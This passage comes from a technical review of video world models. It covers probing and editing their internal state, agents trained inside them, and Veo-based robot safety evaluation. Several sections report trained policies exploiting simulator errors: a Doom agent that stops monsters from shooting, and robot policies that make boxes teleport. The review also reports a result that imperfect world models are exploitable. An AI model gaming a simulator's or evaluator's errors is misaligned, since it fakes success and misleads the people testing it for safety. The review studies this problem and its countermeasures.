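where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each change in the activations. The direction affects only the constant in front of $\alpha^2$. If the pushes are spread evenly from zero upward, $\alpha$ and $\alpha^2$ have a correlation of 0.97 whatever the direction, which is the figure Zhang found.

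Pushes along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as equal pushes along the ball directions, so the direction clearly matters. But Zhang reports no pushes of the same length in random directions, so we can't tell whether the ball directions matter more than random ones. The test also measures only how much the prediction changes, not whether the ball appears where the edit should have put it.

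*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) does include such controls. Its small models predict lists of object positions instead of video. Liu and Chen removed the directions that probes associated with contact or with hidden objects, then compared the damage with what happened when they removed random directions or directions found with shuffled labels. The clearest effect came from removing contact directions during collisions. Removing the hidden-object directions also harmed predictions while an object was out of sight, but the comparison with the controls was mixed.

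### Speed, gravity and direction in large video models

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, probed three large video generators: Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). They simulated 200 clips of each of three scenes: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying in an arc under gravity that varies from clip to clip. They then added noise to each clip's latents, ran one denoising pass and trained probes on the tokens around the object (1% to 2% of the total).

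The table gives $R^2$ at a moderate noise level, averaged over ten layers. The numbers in parentheses are for the same kind of probe on the network's noisy input.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
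| Angle between two approaching balls | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

A linear probe can already read the rolling speed from the input, so the high scores in the first row are weak evidence of what the network computes. But the network has to combine information from several frames to work out gravity and launch angle, and a probe can read both at the object's own tokens from the first few layers onward.

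The probes for Wan and CogVideoX also worked on scenes with a different floor, a can instead of a ball, a new camera angle or five balls instead of two. After the researchers refitted only the scale and offset on ten clips, the median $R^2$ was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but 0.30 for Open-Sora. So Open-Sora's high scores on familiar scenes partly depended on how those scenes looked.

These networks received a noisy copy of the whole clip, including its end, so the scores show only that a network can measure the fall in a clip it is given. It may still generate falls at the wrong rate, as a version of CogVideoX did in WorldBench.

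Kneifl and colleagues managed to edit one part of the state in the generated video, the direction of a rolling ball. They chose random starting noise from which the model generated a ball rolling left, then pushed the activations along the probe's "right" direction during the early, noisy part of generation. In all three models, this made the ball roll right more often than a text prompt did. The prompt alone reversed the ball in 30% of cases for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Pushing along the "left" direction never reversed it, but this is a lenient control because the ball was already rolling left. Random directions would again be a stricter one. They could not steer any other quantity, partly because their best probes for the others average over tokens, and adding the same vector to every token did not work.

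*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why such edits are hard. The paper studies two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which turn video into features for other programs and don't generate frames. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but could read the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. At that same depth, probes began to tell possible events from impossible ones, and their accuracy in V-JEPA 2 jumped from about 50% to between 85% and 95%.

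To test whether the network needs these layers for motion, Joseph and colleagues suppressed the layers' attention between nearby patches and frames. The score for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at classifying still images barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%), so the intervention hadn't broken the network as a whole.

Direction of motion was spread over 40 to 50 independent probe directions. When the researchers pushed the activations along only one of them, the direction of motion they then read from the activations was still more than 80° from the target. Pushing along all of them reduced the error to under 0.5°. The researchers measured this error with a probe, so the result shows that a probe can read the new direction of motion from the changed activations, but not that the network's predictions would follow it.

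Esmati and colleagues, whose probes on Wan could tell possible from impossible events, also looked for the layers responsible. The probes worked best at layer 22 of 30 in the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan, layer 21 in CogVideoX and layer 17 in a third generator, LTX. But when the researchers added noise to one layer of Wan at a time during generation, layers 3 to 5 had the largest effect on the video's plausibility, scored with the same probes. The layer where a fact is easiest to read may therefore be the wrong place to change it.

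Their probes also recovered numerical quantities from Kang and colleagues' ball clips. For a ball flying in an arc, the probes predicted starting position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 in all three generators, and starting speed with an $R^2$ of 0.88 in Wan and about 0.99 in the other two.

### Was the information already in the input?

Esmati and colleagues concluded that the network constructs the signal for impossible events, because a linear probe on the compressed video it receives did no better than chance. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) disputes this. A layer's activations are calculated from the compressed video, the prompt and random noise, so they can't contain information about the event that all of these lack. The network can only make information already in its inputs easier to read.

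Ghorbani then found the signal in Wan's compressed video. The method divides each frame into a 4-by-4 grid and calculates how much each part changes from one frame to the next, ignoring whether the change is up or down. A linear probe given these amounts for a possible and an impossible version of a scene picked the possible one 78% of the time, or 80% when it also had the grid values themselves. Probes without these unsigned changes scored 50% to 55%. When an object vanishes, one part of the frame changes abruptly, and a linear probe can't ignore the sign of that change by itself because it only adds and subtracts.

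So a linear probe at chance doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the input, and the earlier result for Wan is weaker evidence that the network computes the physics itself. The network probably still adds something useful. On single videos, Ghorbani's method was right only 62% of the time, compared with 81% for the probes on Wan's activations, although that figure also averages in a second benchmark.

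Ghorbani also tested the broader claim that generators' layers hold information missing from their output, using models that generate human movement as joint positions. At each denoising step, such a model produces an estimate of the finished motion. Simple probes made the layers seem to hold more information than this estimate. But once Ghorbani tuned the probes on the estimate as carefully as those on the layers, adding a layer to the estimate improved the prediction of the final motion's balance and time in the air by at most 0.01. The exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the layers of one model, MDM, added about 0.08 in $R^2$ a fifth of the way through denoising and under 0.02 by 60% of the way. Nobody has yet run this comparison on a video generator.

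### Editing an Othello board and moving a disc

A more decisive way to test a state edit is to make the same change in a simulator and compare the results. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of legal Othello moves, without showing it a board. Probes could read the color of the disc on each square, and when the researchers edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe could read the board if it labeled discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

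Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, asked what makes such edits possible. They trained the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, on different worlds, so that differences in the results should come from the worlds.

Four of the worlds were versions of Othello. In the standard game, a player must place a token so that it encloses a line of the opponent's tokens, which then flip to the player's color. The researchers changed one or both of these rules:

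- Adjacent-flip: a token may go next to any token of the player's own color. Flipping still happens, but only 0.27 tokens flip per move, compared with 2.2 in the standard game.
- Adjacent-noflip: the same placement rule, but tokens never flip.
- Standard-noflip: the standard placement rule without flipping. Every game then fills the same checkerboard pattern, so the color of a token depends only on its square.

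The other world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move at constant speed across a flat area in front of a fixed observer. The observer sends out a fan of 128 rays, and each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, so a frame is a single row of 128 values. The main cue to a disc's distance is how many rays hit it. The true state is eight numbers, which give the position and velocity of each disc.

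In Othello, an edit flips one token after 20 moves. In Rayworld, it moves one disc to a new place without changing its velocity. The researchers compared three ways to make the matching change to the activations $z$, where $s^*$ is the state they want:

- Pseudoinverse injection makes the smallest change that brings a linear probe's reading to the target: $z^* = z + \alpha W^{+}\,(s^* - Wz - b)$. Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, and $\alpha=1$ reaches the target exactly.
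- Gradient steering uses a nonlinear probe $f$ and takes 100 small steps that reduce the difference between its reading and the target: $z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L}(f(z), s^*)$. It repeats this at later layers.
- The inverse map does without a probe. It is a small network $g$, trained to predict activations from the state, and its output replaces the activations at one layer: $z^* = g(s^*)$.

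None of the three methods trains on examples of what should happen after an edit. The researchers scored the result with the Edit Index,

$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{original}}-d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{original}}+d_{\text{edited}}},$$

where $d_{\text{original}}$ and $d_{\text{edited}}$ are the distances from the network's new prediction to what the simulator shows next without and with the edit. Only the squares or rays that the edit should affect count. The index is −1 if the prediction still matches the original world and +1 if it matches the edited one. A value of +0.82 means that the prediction is about ten times closer to the edited world, and +0.59 means about four times. An edit counts as successful if the index is at least +0.4 and the error over the whole output falls by at least a quarter.

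The first two columns of numbers in the table show how well a linear probe reads the state, from 0 (no better than a fixed guess) to 1 (perfect). The last three columns give the Edit Index.

| World | Read from the input | Read from the network | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent-flip | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
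| Adjacent-noflip | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard-noflip | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.31 | 0.87 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld with vanishing discs | 0.22 | 0.91 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |

Editing was hardest on the boards that were easiest to read. In standard-noflip, the probe was perfect even on an untrained network, because the color of a token follows from its square. The network never had to store the color separately, so there was nothing for an edit to change. In standard Othello, where each move can flip tokens across the board, the network has to compute the colors, and all three methods could change them.

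The failure on adjacent-noflip is less complete than the table suggests. The network still needs the colors in this game because they decide which moves are legal. When the researchers trained the inverse map only on positions after 20 moves, it reached +0.86. The same map also worked two moves earlier or later, but failed after an odd number of moves, when it was the other player's turn. The network seems to represent the colors in a form that depends on whose turn it is, which a single map for the whole game did not capture.

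In Rayworld, the discs' positions could be read with probes, but using the probes to edit the network's activations did not move the discs. With pseudoinverse injection, the probe's reading matched the target exactly, yet the predicted frame hardly changed. The inverse map did move the disc in the prediction, so suitable activations exist, but the probe directions don't lead to them. If the researchers had tried only the probe-based methods, they might have concluded that the position could not be set.

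### A board in the middle, or a picture taking shape

The two kinds of network responded differently to edits made one layer at a time. In standard Othello, pseudoinverse injection and the inverse map worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 on. The network seems to work out the board state by the middle layers and then use it to calculate the legal moves. When the researchers stopped the last two layers from attending to earlier moves, the network's predictions barely got worse.

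The Rayworld network has no such stage. Brodjian and colleagues fed the activations after each layer straight into the output layer and found a rough version of the next frame after layer 3 and most of it after layer 5. They suggest that the network shifts the recent frames and refines the result, without forming a map of where the discs are. If so, the inverse map sets the prediction correctly by writing something into the network that is closer to a rough picture of the next frame than to a description of the discs' state.

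Steering with the probes worked better when the researchers divided a disc's possible positions into a few bins, grouping together all positions that light up the same rays. In a version of Rayworld with only five rays, this raised gradient steering from −0.10 to +0.60. In the eight-ray version, a plain grid that ignored the rays also helped, but less than bins based on what the observer sees. So whether a fact looks editable can depend on how the researcher describes it.

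The version with vanishing discs is closest to a look-away test. A disc disappears for 1 to 12 frames, and the network has to keep track of its position. In the other versions, a nonlinear probe read the state nearly as well from an untrained network as from the trained one. With vanishing discs, the probe scored 0.98 on the trained network and 0.87 on the untrained one, which suggests that training taught the network to keep track of hidden discs. But these scores also cover frames with visible discs, so they don't show how accurate the network was while a disc was hidden.

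### What a network has to keep

Brodjian and colleagues explain these results with an idea from computational mechanics, the causal state. This is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction. Two histories $x_{\le t}$ and $x'_{\le t}$ belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that could be observed later:

$$x_{\le t}\sim x'_{\le t} \iff P(o_{>t}\mid x_{\le t},u_{>t}) = P(o_{>t}\mid x'_{\le t},u_{>t}) \quad\text{for all } u_{>t}.$$

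Here $o_{>t}$ stands for future observations and $u_{>t}$ for future external inputs, such as camera positions or an agent's actions. Training a network only to predict does not reward it for keeping any distinction that makes no difference to this equation.

A perfect predictor has to distinguish the two runs with the shut drawer, one with two cups inside and one with none, if the possible actions include opening the drawer. If no drawer in the training video ever reopens, both histories predict the same future, and the network can drop the count without losing accuracy. A larger network trained on the same video would gain no accuracy by keeping the count either.

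This suggests that training the network for more possible futures could help. Brodjian and colleagues tried this in Rayworld by drawing every frame from a different viewpoint and revealing the next viewpoint only after the network had processed the current frame. The network had to calculate the next frame from its existing activations alone, so those activations had to work for any viewpoint. In the eight-ray version, this raised the Edit Index from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller (−0.02 to +0.20 for injection and −0.10 to +0.14 for steering), and neither method reached the threshold for success.

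Varying the viewpoint was not enough to produce the gain. In another version, five observers around the discs all contributed to every frame, so the network never had to prepare for an unknown view. This made the positions very easy to read, but pseudoinverse injection still scored only +0.02. Withholding the viewpoint didn't help either if the network had access to the whole history once it was given the viewpoint. In that case, pseudoinverse injection scored −0.79.

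That last result matters for video world models because an agent's actions are also inputs that aren't available to the model in advance. Training on many different actions should therefore push the model toward keeping a fuller state. But a model that can attend to all the frames in its context window is more like the version that could look back. It can retrieve what it needs from old frames after the action arrives, so it may never form a summary that a tester could read or set.

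The causal state also doesn't fully explain the Rayworld result, because it determines which facts a perfect predictor needs but not how a network stores them. In one version, the discs had smooth shading, so even a tiny shift changed the picture and the network needed almost exact positions. A linear probe could read those positions with an $R^2$ of 0.96, but pseudoinverse injection still scored −0.09.

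### Edits that last one step

All these scores measure only the next prediction, but a test of a robot might last hundreds of steps. In 32 Rayworld cases, the inverse map scored +0.61 on the frame right after the edit and −0.63 one frame later. The disc jumped back to its old path because a transformer processes its history again at every step, and all but one frame of that history showed the disc on that path.

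Brodjian and colleagues made an edit last by changing the earlier frames as well. They calculated where the moved disc would have been in each earlier frame, set the network's activations to match, and had the network generate a new history frame by frame. The disc then stayed on its new path in rollouts of 15 steps. This works in Rayworld because the motion is simple enough to calculate backward, which is rarely possible for a scene such as a kitchen. The new frames also drift away from the correct ones, so errors could build up in longer runs.

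The networks are far smaller than current video generators such as Wan 2.1, which has about 560 times as many parameters and generates video by diffusion, a method Brodjian and colleagues did not test. The reversed rolling ball shows that a large generator can be steered, but it involved one ball on a bare floor and a direction chosen before generation began. To use state edits in a safety test, a tester would have to change one fact partway through a rollout, such as whether a burner is on, and have the rest of the video follow from it.

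## Minecraft: an agent trained inside a video world model

Researchers can use probes and edits to look for state inside a network. A more practical approach is to train an agent entirely inside a video world model and then put it in the real environment, where habits it learned from the model's errors about state should fail. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues presented in September 2025, learned to play Minecraft this way.

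Much of Minecraft's state is discrete. A block stays where the player puts it until something removes it. Recipes need exact ingredients, such as three iron ingots and two sticks for an iron pickaxe. The player also needs the right tool in hand, because a stone pickaxe can't mine a diamond. Some of this state also persists off screen, such as most of the inventory, which is hidden until the player opens it.

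To get a diamond, a player must first obtain a series of items, from logs to an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### Learning without the real game

The training data consist of 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with their mouse and keyboard actions and a log of events such as crafting an item. Dreamer 4 never plays the real game during training, which has three stages:

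1. The world model learns to predict the video from earlier frames and actions.
2. The network receives an extra input that names one of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, and gains two small output networks, called heads. The policy head learns to imitate the players' actions. The reward head learns from the event log to predict when a task is complete.
3. The policy practices in generated rollouts, each of which continues a stretch of recorded play. The policy head picks the actions, the world model generates the results, and the reward head scores them.

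In the third stage, the world model stays fixed. A value head learns to estimate the rewards still to come, using the target

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big),\qquad \gamma = 0.997,$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the value head's own estimate, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the later steps of the rollout get. Training makes an action more likely if the result is at least as good as the value head's estimate, and less likely otherwise. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates people.

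Hafner and colleagues also took two precautions to keep the world model from making tasks too easy for the agent. In the second stage, half the clips show players completing a task, and the other half are a uniform sample. The world model trains only on the uniform sample, because training on the successful clips would make it generate too many successes. The part of the network that predicts the video also has no access to the task, so the task can affect what happens next only through the agent's actions.

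The researchers then ran each agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. Every episode started in a random world with an empty inventory. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item. The first three agents were trained only to imitate the recorded players. One started from an untrained network, one from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and one from the world model.

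| Item | Untrained network | Gemma 3 | World model | Dreamer 4 (with practice in rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
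| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds without any practice in the real game, though it did so in only seven of 1,000 episodes. Practice in generated rollouts made little difference for items up to the stone pickaxe but raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. Learning to predict video had already raised that rate by more, since an agent trained by imitation from an untrained network made the iron pickaxe in only 0.6% of episodes.

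The agent also had a fixed list of 25 tasks with quantities to follow during the test, starting with ten logs and 20 planks and ending with diamonds. This meant it didn't have to work out which items it needed or how many.

### A person plays inside the model

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model directly by having a person play inside it. The player received a starting frame and tried to complete a task, such as building a three-by-three wall, riding a boat, using a furnace, or looking away from an object and back. The player completed 14 of the 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's world model, five in the large version of Oasis, and none in the small version of Oasis or in Lucid-v1. The researchers left out another model, MineWorld, because it generates only two frames per second.

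The large Oasis model could place torches and open a door, but it failed at building. After the player placed a few blocks, the model added large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion". This behavior looks like the imitation of similar examples in the ball experiments, because a few blocks in a row are often the start of a building in recorded play.

This is good evidence that Dreamer 4's model handles placed blocks and held tools over short periods. But the sample is small, with only 16 tasks chosen by the developers, and the researchers say the model is far from a full copy of the game. It stays consistent only within its 9.6-second window, and inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. An ingot that turns into another item is an error of discrete state. Because Minecraft recipes require exact ingredients, a policy practicing in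 the model could learn from such errors that a recipe works with the wrong ingredients or fails with the right ones.

### Why training finds a model's errors

A policy that trains in a world model gets its reward from the model, so it gains as much from an error in its favor as from real skill. Suppose 1,000 policies each succeed half the time in reality, and the model's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations too high, so the policy that looks best will seem to succeed 66% of the time. Ranking a few finished policies carries much less of this risk than reinforcement learning, which tries a vast number of variations and keeps whatever scores well.

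*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem as a reversed ranking. If $J$ is a policy's average total reward, a model is exploitable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi).$$

The paper proves that if policies can change their behavior over time without restriction, such a pair exists for every model whose ranking of policies differs at all from their ranking in reality, except in trivial cases where all policies score the same. The proof doesn't imply that training will find the pair or that the loss will be large. For a relaxed definition with a set tolerance, the paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a policy can plan in the model without exploiting it.

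### Monsters that never shoot

In an early and clear example, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent inside a generated level of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the agent has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. The world model had learned from 10,000 runs in which an agent moved at random.

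In some runs of early experiments, the agent moved in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. It could also move in ways that put out fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually leads to situations far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their agent also received the model's hidden activations as input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated those activations.

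They addressed this by adding randomness. The model predicts a probability distribution for the next frame, and a temperature setting, $\tau$, controls how widely the samples vary. This randomness makes a trick unreliable if it depends on one precise response from the model.

| Temperature | Score in the generated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
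| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters never shot, whatever the agent did, because the model could no longer switch between the discrete outcomes of shooting and not shooting. The agent survived almost to the limit in this harmless world, but did slightly worse in the real game than an agent moving at random (210).

With too much randomness, though, fireballs fly erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so it has less to learn from. At a temperature of 1.30, its score in the real game fell to 753. The researchers found the best setting by comparing scores in the real game, which developers can't easily do if they want to avoid real trials. Added randomness also suits training better than testing, because it deliberately makes the simulation less like the real environment.

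### Robots that learn the model's mistakes

Robot policies exploit newer video models in a similar way. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. Their world model has 1.4 billion parameters and an architecture based on Dreamer 4. In one generated rollout, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box toward itself with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

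To correct these errors, Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box didn't move, and trained the model further on the recordings. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for a policy trained only to imitate people. They compared rollouts visually to show the effect of this retraining but didn't report success rates before and after it, so we can't tell how much it contributed.

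This remedy requires developers to run a policy on a real robot when they already know it has learned something false. That is acceptable if the error concerns a box on a table, but not if the policy has learned that a person in the robot's path will disappear.

Amigo and colleagues trained their policies from scratch, without any constraint to keep them close to human behavior. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from imitated behavior probably makes such exploits less likely, because it keeps the agent near situations that the recordings cover. The penalty also makes the agent less likely to discover a good strategy that no player used.

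*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the world model shows a successful grasp while the real robot misses. To counter such mismatches, *WoVR* starts some rollouts from recorded frames close to the difficult part of the task, so that fewer errors build up before it. After a first round of training, it also runs the improved policy in the real environment and updates the world model with the results, much as World-VLA-Loop does.

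WoVR tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, using an ordinary simulator in place of the real world. Starting from a policy trained to imitate one demonstration per task, WoVR raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video model, reached 50.9% with the same number of runs in the simulator. On the longest tasks, WMPO did not improve on the starting policy (13.8%), while WoVR reached 35.8%. WoVR also has a more accurate video model, so the countermeasures may not explain the whole difference.

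*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the newest version, divides long tasks into stages and starts short rollouts at the beginning of each one. On a real robot, success at a four-stage phone-packing task rose from 30% to 75%, and the average gain over six real tasks was 16.7 percentage points. WoVR+ also limits randomness in the robot's actions to make its exploratory movements smoother, because jerky actions worsen the world model's predictions. Ha and Schmidhuber, by contrast, made the generated world more random to prevent exploits.

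Short rollouts from recorded frames also help with hidden state, because each one starts from a scene that really happened. But the agent may then not be penalized for a mistake whose consequences appear two stages later. If a robot leaves a burner on in the first stage and the fire would start in the third, no single rollout contains both the mistake and the fire.

Another option is to check whether the model's training data cover the situations the policy visits. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends making policy updates depend on such a check, but warns that passing it doesn't prove the policy will do better in reality.

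Training agents to imitate people can also avoid the search for errors altogether. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had people control a robot inside a video model. Policies trained to imitate the recordings performed about as well as policies trained on the same amount of real data. A person showing how to grasp a mug has no reason to look for a movement that makes it teleport, but a policy can still learn from any errors that occur in the recordings.

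### SIMA 2 in Genie's worlds

Google DeepMind has also put a general game-playing agent into generated worlds. The agent, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), builds on the company's Gemini model and was first trained only in video games and research environments. The researchers then placed it in realistic worlds generated by Genie 3, where it could find its way to places named in its instructions. They give examples of this but no success rates.

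In a second experiment, SIMA 2 practiced in Genie 3's urban worlds, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. A Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on these scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practiced.

This is weak evidence about how well Genie 3 keeps track of state. Most of the tasks involve navigation, which depends much less on counts, recipes or hidden changes than crafting does. The new landscapes also came from Genie 3, so an error common to all its worlds would not lower the score. And a generated world has no game engine records to confirm that the agent reached the right object.

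### How much state did the agent need?

Practice in the generated game raised Dreamer 4's success rate for iron pickaxes in the real game from 16.9% to 29.0%. This is evidence that its world model gets many rules right, because practice would probably not have helped this much if crafting in the generated game had followed no consistent recipe.

However, the world model never had to keep track of a whole game. In the successful episodes, the agent took an average of 20.7 minutes to reach a diamond, about 130 times the length of the model's memory. During training, each rollout started from recorded play, so the frames could show the correct blocks and tools. Distant rewards also had little effect, because with $\gamma = 0.997$ and 20 steps per second, a reward one minute away has less than 3% of the weight of an immediate one. During the test, the agent played the real game, which kept track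 of the inventory. An agent can therefore learn useful skills in a world model that would lose track of the agent's inventory within a minute.

An agent can also do well despite a model's errors if its task doesn't depend on them. The Doom model didn't track the number of monsters correctly, yet the best agent trained in it survived for 1,092 steps in the real game. Dodging a fireball requires knowing where the fireball is, but not how many monsters there are. A safety test that depended on the number of monsters would have given wrong results in the same model.

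An agent's failure doesn't prove that the world model is bad either. In the box-lifting task, Amigo and colleagues trained two policies in the same world model. The policy trained with their own method succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts, while the one trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm, succeeded in only 1.

The main danger for testing is evaluating an agent in the same world model it was trained in. The agent may have learned to exploit the model's errors, and the test will count those exploits as successes. The low-temperature Doom agent, for example, got a nearly perfect score in its own generated game but did worse than random in the real one.

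## Robots: testing safety in a simulator built on Veo

A policy that has never trained in a world model can't have learned to exploit that model's errors, as the Doom agent did. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team tested policies of this kind, which had learned from people controlling real robots. The team used generated video partly to look for dangerous behavior, because testing for it in the real world could injure someone or break the robot.

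### From robot poses to video

The simulator is a version of Veo 2, an older model than the Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 used in the maze tests. The Gemini Robotics Team trained it further on a large collection of robot recordings. Given an image of the scene and a sequence of future robot poses, it generates the frames that follow. The robot has two arms and four cameras: one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as tiles of a single picture, so less of the scene is hidden from every camera at once. A cup hidden behind a gripper in the overhead view may still be visible from the side.

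Each test starts from real camera images and a written instruction. The policy chooses one second of movement at a time, and the model generates what the cameras would show. A person then watches the 8-second video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The team tested eight versions of one policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. It varied the positions of objects, the clutter around them, the backdrop and the wording of the instruction, which sometimes had typos or was in Spanish. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which the team also ran on real robots. Including the tests of changed scenes described below, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials.

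### Measuring agreement with real trials

The team used two measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation shows how closely the predicted success rates $y_i$ follow a straight line when plotted against the real rates $x_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

It is 1 if all the points lie on a rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) concerns the order of the policies instead. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the size of the violation is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV takes the largest violation for each of the $n$ policies and averages them:

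$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|x_i-x_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[(y_i<y_j)\neq(x_i<x_j)\big].$$

Here is an example with three invented policies.

| Policy | Real success (%) | Predicted success (%) | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 0.05 |
| C | 55 | 35 | 0.05 |

Only B and C are in the wrong order, so the MMRV is $(0+0.05+0.05)/3\approx0.03$. Swapping two nearly equal policies adds little to the MMRV. If the simulator had predicted 25% for A, it would have ranked the best policy last, and the MMRV would have been $(0.25+0.20+0.25)/3\approx0.23$.

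Neither measure penalizes predictions that are consistently too high or too low. The Pearson correlation in this example is 0.91, although every prediction is 20 to 30 points below the real rate.

The real results have the same pattern. The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. The Gemini Robotics Team lists contact with small objects among the model's weaknesses, which may explain part of the underestimate. Mei and colleagues point out that such predictions are still useful for ranking policies. However, whether a robot is safe enough to use depends on its actual accident rate.

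A pessimistic simulator can make a robot look safer than it is, because many accidents require some competence. If the generated robot fumbles the laptop lid, it never shuts the lid on whatever is lying on the keyboard, and the test misses a hazard that the more capable real robot would cause.

### Changing the scene

The team then tested the policies in conditions that were absent from their training. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changed the overhead picture, and another fine-tuned copy of Veo 2 generated the other three camera views to match. The four kinds of change were a colored cloth as background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The team reproduced these scenes with real objects to check the predictions.

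For the best policy, the simulator predicted that extra toys would do the least harm, a new background more and an unfamiliar object the most. Across the kinds of change, the MMRV was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86. An MMRV above zero means at least one pair of conditions was tied or in the wrong order. If only one pair among the four conditions was, their real success rates differed by 12 points. The correlation is also weak evidence because it is based on only four points. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation at least this far from zero 14% of the time.

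The team also compared five policies under each kind of change. Predictions correlated strongly with real results, especially for backgrounds and toys. All five policies did badly with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict. The videos still helped explain these failures. For example, when instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a banana, which had been in its training data.

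### Searching for hazards

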